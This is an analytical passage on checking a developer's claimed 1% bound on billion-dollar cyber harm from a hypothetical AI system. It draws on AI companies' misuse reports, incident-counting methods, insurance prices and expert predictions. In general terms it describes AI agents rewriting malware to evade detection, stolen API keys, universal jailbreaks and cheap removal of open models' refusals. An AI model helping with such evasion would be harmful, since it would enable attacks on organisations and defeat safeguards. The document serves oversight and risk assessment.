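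Suppose investigators can attribute only a third of the incidents that S causes. If the prediction of 2 is right, they should expect to find 0.67 incidents. The warning level should then fall from six incidents to three, because they would have a 3% chance of finding three or more. If the true rate were 6, they would find about 2 and might wrongly conclude that the model was accurate.

Developers can estimate how many incidents they miss by comparing two independent lists. In a hypothetical example, if a developer finds four incidents in its logs, insurers and security firms find three, and two appear on both lists, the estimated total is 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6. The method probably underestimates the total because the largest attacks are likely to appear on both lists.

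Identifying the model used is often the hardest part. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a paid account. The hacktivist rotated the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. Another group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, so a criminal who bought that access could unknowingly give the police the wrong model's name.

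Investigators outside the AI company have less evidence. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google did not think they had used its own Gemini model, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Even if Google is right, investigators would need to identify the model the criminals did use before they could test the claim about S.

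### What Anthropic's misuse report adds

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from cyberattacks to biological misuse. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have additional safeguards. The safeguards may have stopped such activity, attackers may have preferred models that were easier to use, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

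The cyber cases involve attackers of very different kinds:

- A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations. Its AI agents rewrote its malware whenever a security product detected it.
- A Chinese-speaking group, at least two of whose members were undergraduates, found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month.
- The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine for exposing members of a political movement.
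- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another break-in, the attacker reached thousands of a provider's customers.

Anthropic concludes that attackers' goals now distinguish criminals from states better than their skill does. This bears on the example's assumption that S adds 0.5 percentage points to the success rate of OC1 and OC2 attackers and 3 points to that of stronger ones. If the weaker attackers also gained 3 points, their extra incidents after safeguards would rise from 0.2 to 1.2 a year, and the total from 2 to 3. But the cases don't show that typical hobbyists gain that much, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones it had found.

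The ShinyHunters break-ins are the most relevant to a $1 billion threshold. Under the definition used for S, all losses from one attacker's entry into one provider count as a single incident. The report mostly measures harm in stolen records and organisations reached, so a reviewer can't tell from it how many of the attacks caused more than $10 million in losses. In one hotel-booking and financial technology case, the attacker sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million.

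These cases omit attackers Anthropic never noticed and those who used only other companies' models. According to its *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic finds cases through its own detection tools and enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, and publishes what it has learned "when relevant". Anthropic also defines uplift relative to attacks without AI, which is the wrong baseline for S.

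A larger Anthropic dataset has a similar limitation. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques involved. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise may come from better detection. Their score measures how concerning an account's activity is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

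To tell whether a rise in flagged sessions reflects better detection or more misuse, a developer could have people review a random sample of security-related sessions every quarter, including sessions the automated tools hadn't flagged. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, one malicious session in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten malicious sessions. If the tools had flagged six of them, the developer could roughly estimate that the tools miss 40% of malicious sessions. An estimate based on ten sessions is very uncertain, but the developer could narrow it by combining several quarters.

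### OpenAI, Google and the duty to report

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, so it does not count cyber incidents. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, the Russian operators asked OpenAI's models to find events they could take credit for without having been involved, so attackers' own records may include events they did not cause. OpenAI could not confirm all of the operators' claims, and it did not disclose how many accounts it had banned.

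Google can see more of what happens to victims because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. Its September report drew on Mandiant's cases, misuse of Gemini and activity in criminal forums, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). It describes a campaign that could steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in six hours.

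The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that attackers now use AI agents to compare software before and after an update, work out which flaw the update fixed, and write and test an exploit. Google's chief analyst said attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. This suggests that an estimate for S should give as much weight to the number of attempts as to new kinds of attack.

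| | Anthropic, September | OpenAI, October | Google, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Seven kinds of misuse, including cyber | Two influence operations | Misuse of AI by cyber attackers |
| Models | Claude | OpenAI's models | Gemini and others |
| Use for testing a cyber bound | Detailed cases from the provider's side | Very little | Attack methods across several models |

A test of S needs a list of incidents with the model, the damage and the likely alternative for each, and none of the three reports contains one. Incident-reporting laws don't provide this list either. California's SB 53 has a 15-day reporting rule, but it would probably not cover a $20 million ransomware attack directed by a criminal, because the law is aimed at much larger harms and at attacks that a model carries out unsupervised. New York's law doesn't take effect until 2027.

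The developer of S would therefore have to promise more than the law requires. It could agree to tell the panel within 15 days about any attack that probably did more than $10 million of damage and in which the attacker appears to have used S. Insurers and security firms could also send the panel cases, so the test would not depend only on what the developer detects.

### When to reopen the claim

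Some changes invalidate one of the claim's inputs and should reopen the claim even before any incidents are counted. The thresholds below are invented for S and, like the terms of the claim, are fixed before release.

| Change | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard failure | One universal jailbreak works on the live system for more than 18 days, or all of them together for more than 73 days in the year | Block exploit writing and penetration testing for every account until a fix survives new red-team tests, and re-estimate the 20% left by safeguards |
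| Stronger tools around the model | In a quarterly test with the best public attack software, S completes 50% more runs than before release | Re-estimate the added chance of success, and tighten safeguards if S would cause more than 2 extra incidents a year |
| Stolen weights | The developer or regulator finds good evidence that an outsider has a working copy | Warn the regulator and major software suppliers within a day, and replace the separate estimate for theft |
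| New access tier | The developer plans to let any account get help that the public tier blocks | Open the tier only after it has its own bound, and add that bound to the existing one |
| Comparable open-weight model | An open model completes at least 80% as many test runs as S with the same budget and tools | Re-estimate the 0.2% chance of success without S, publish the total risk alongside the bound, and keep the safeguards |

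In the earlier invented example, a 20% share corresponded to 73 days of exposure, so each day accounts for about 0.03 incidents above $10 million. The 73 days are a limit on total exposure over the year, not a target for repair time, since an attacker can finish an intrusion in hours.

The quarterly test matters because public attack software is improving and spreading. Anthropic found several groups using programs such as PentAGI, which coordinates AI agents through the stages of an attack, and Hindustan Times lists three more that Google has seen attackers use or test. New access tiers need watching because thieves target them. Anthropic also reports that one Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed.

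An open-weight release is the only change that could lower the estimate for S. Suppose a new open model raises the chance of success without S from 0.2% to 0.7%, while the chance with S stays at 1.2%. S then adds 0.5 percentage points instead of 1, and causes 1 extra incident a year after safeguards instead of 2. But the baseline rises from 2 incidents a year to 7, so the total doubles from 4 to 8. If the developer relaxed its safeguards because S now added less, the total would rise further.

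In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper said that open models reliably stay about six months behind closed ones. He thought an open model might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. He also said that removing an open model's refusals costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that people can already download about 15,000 models altered this way.

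The developer has an incentive to act quickly on that change and slowly on the other four, so the regulator or the panel should run the tests and decide whether S has crossed a threshold. The developer should stop quoting the 1% until it has re-estimated the affected input.

### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Cyber insurance premiums are a limited outside check on the bound. Insurers lose money when they underestimate risk, but premiums also depend on competition between insurers and on how much capital they have, so premiums can fall even when risk hasn't. *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem* (Rosanes, 2026) cites data from the insurance broker Lockton showing that average cyber premiums fell by about 11% in 2025 while incidents became more frequent.

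The effect of one AI system would be too small to see in such prices. With the invented 50% baseline, a system that exactly met the 1% limit would raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident to 50.5%. Even if the price rose in proportion to this chance, it would rise by only 1%, a small fraction of the fall in 2025.

Insurers also cover only part of the damage counted in the claim about serious harm. If insurance covered half of the $800 million that the companies lose in the hypothetical payroll attack, and none of the knock-on losses, insurers would pay $400 million for a $1.6 billion incident. Cyber policies commonly exclude war and failures of public infrastructure, so they would leave out some of the worst state attacks and many of the losses from a blackout.

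The price of a catastrophe bond gives a closer estimate of an exceedance probability. Investors receive a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster passes an agreed size. Suppose a cyber bond pays 6 percentage points more than a safe investment, and investors would lose everything in the disaster. If they demand three times their expected loss, the price implies a 2% chance per year. If they demand only twice, it implies 3%. Nobody can observe that multiple directly, so the price can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk. The bond would also pay out whether or not the attackers used the AI system.

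A contract could isolate S if it paid only when the panel found that an incident met the definition in the claim. The seller would need access to the developer's logs and tests, and would have no past losses to base a price on. For cases like this, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a method they call "dark speculation". One part generates and refines catastrophe scenarios, and the other estimates their likelihood and cost as an insurance underwriter would. They think the main difficulty is listing the possible disasters, because people tend to infer future risks only from past experience. A price produced this way would be another expert judgement, but the people making it would lose money if it were too low.

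### The Belfer Center's predictions

Outsiders can also check the bound by predicting how the first disaster will happen. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October, makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack that AI enables. It also describes two hypothetical attacks and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the paper defines "major" by casualty and damage thresholds like those in SB 53.

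Casper also said in the interview that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks a developer that combines all the best safeguards can make a closed model very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly so. If the first such attack came through a closed model with strong safeguards, it would be evidence against both his view and the 20% assumed for S.

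That test works only if someone rates the safeguards before the attack. Any closed model that helps to cause a disaster will look poorly protected afterwards, so the prediction could never fail if people judged the safeguards by the outcome. The rating could be based on FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to find a jailbreak, with "poor" meaning less than $1,000, for example.

The predictions can't test the 1% itself, because they concern how an attack would happen, not how likely it is. Nobody can check them until a major attack occurs. They are also about terrorism, so a ransomware gang that did $2 billion of damage for money could break the bound for S without testing any of them. Casper's remarks on timing are mostly too loose to check. He expects something to happen "eventually" and sees credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. His forecast about open models is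 easier to test, since at the end of December evaluators can run the best open model through the same cyber tests as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.
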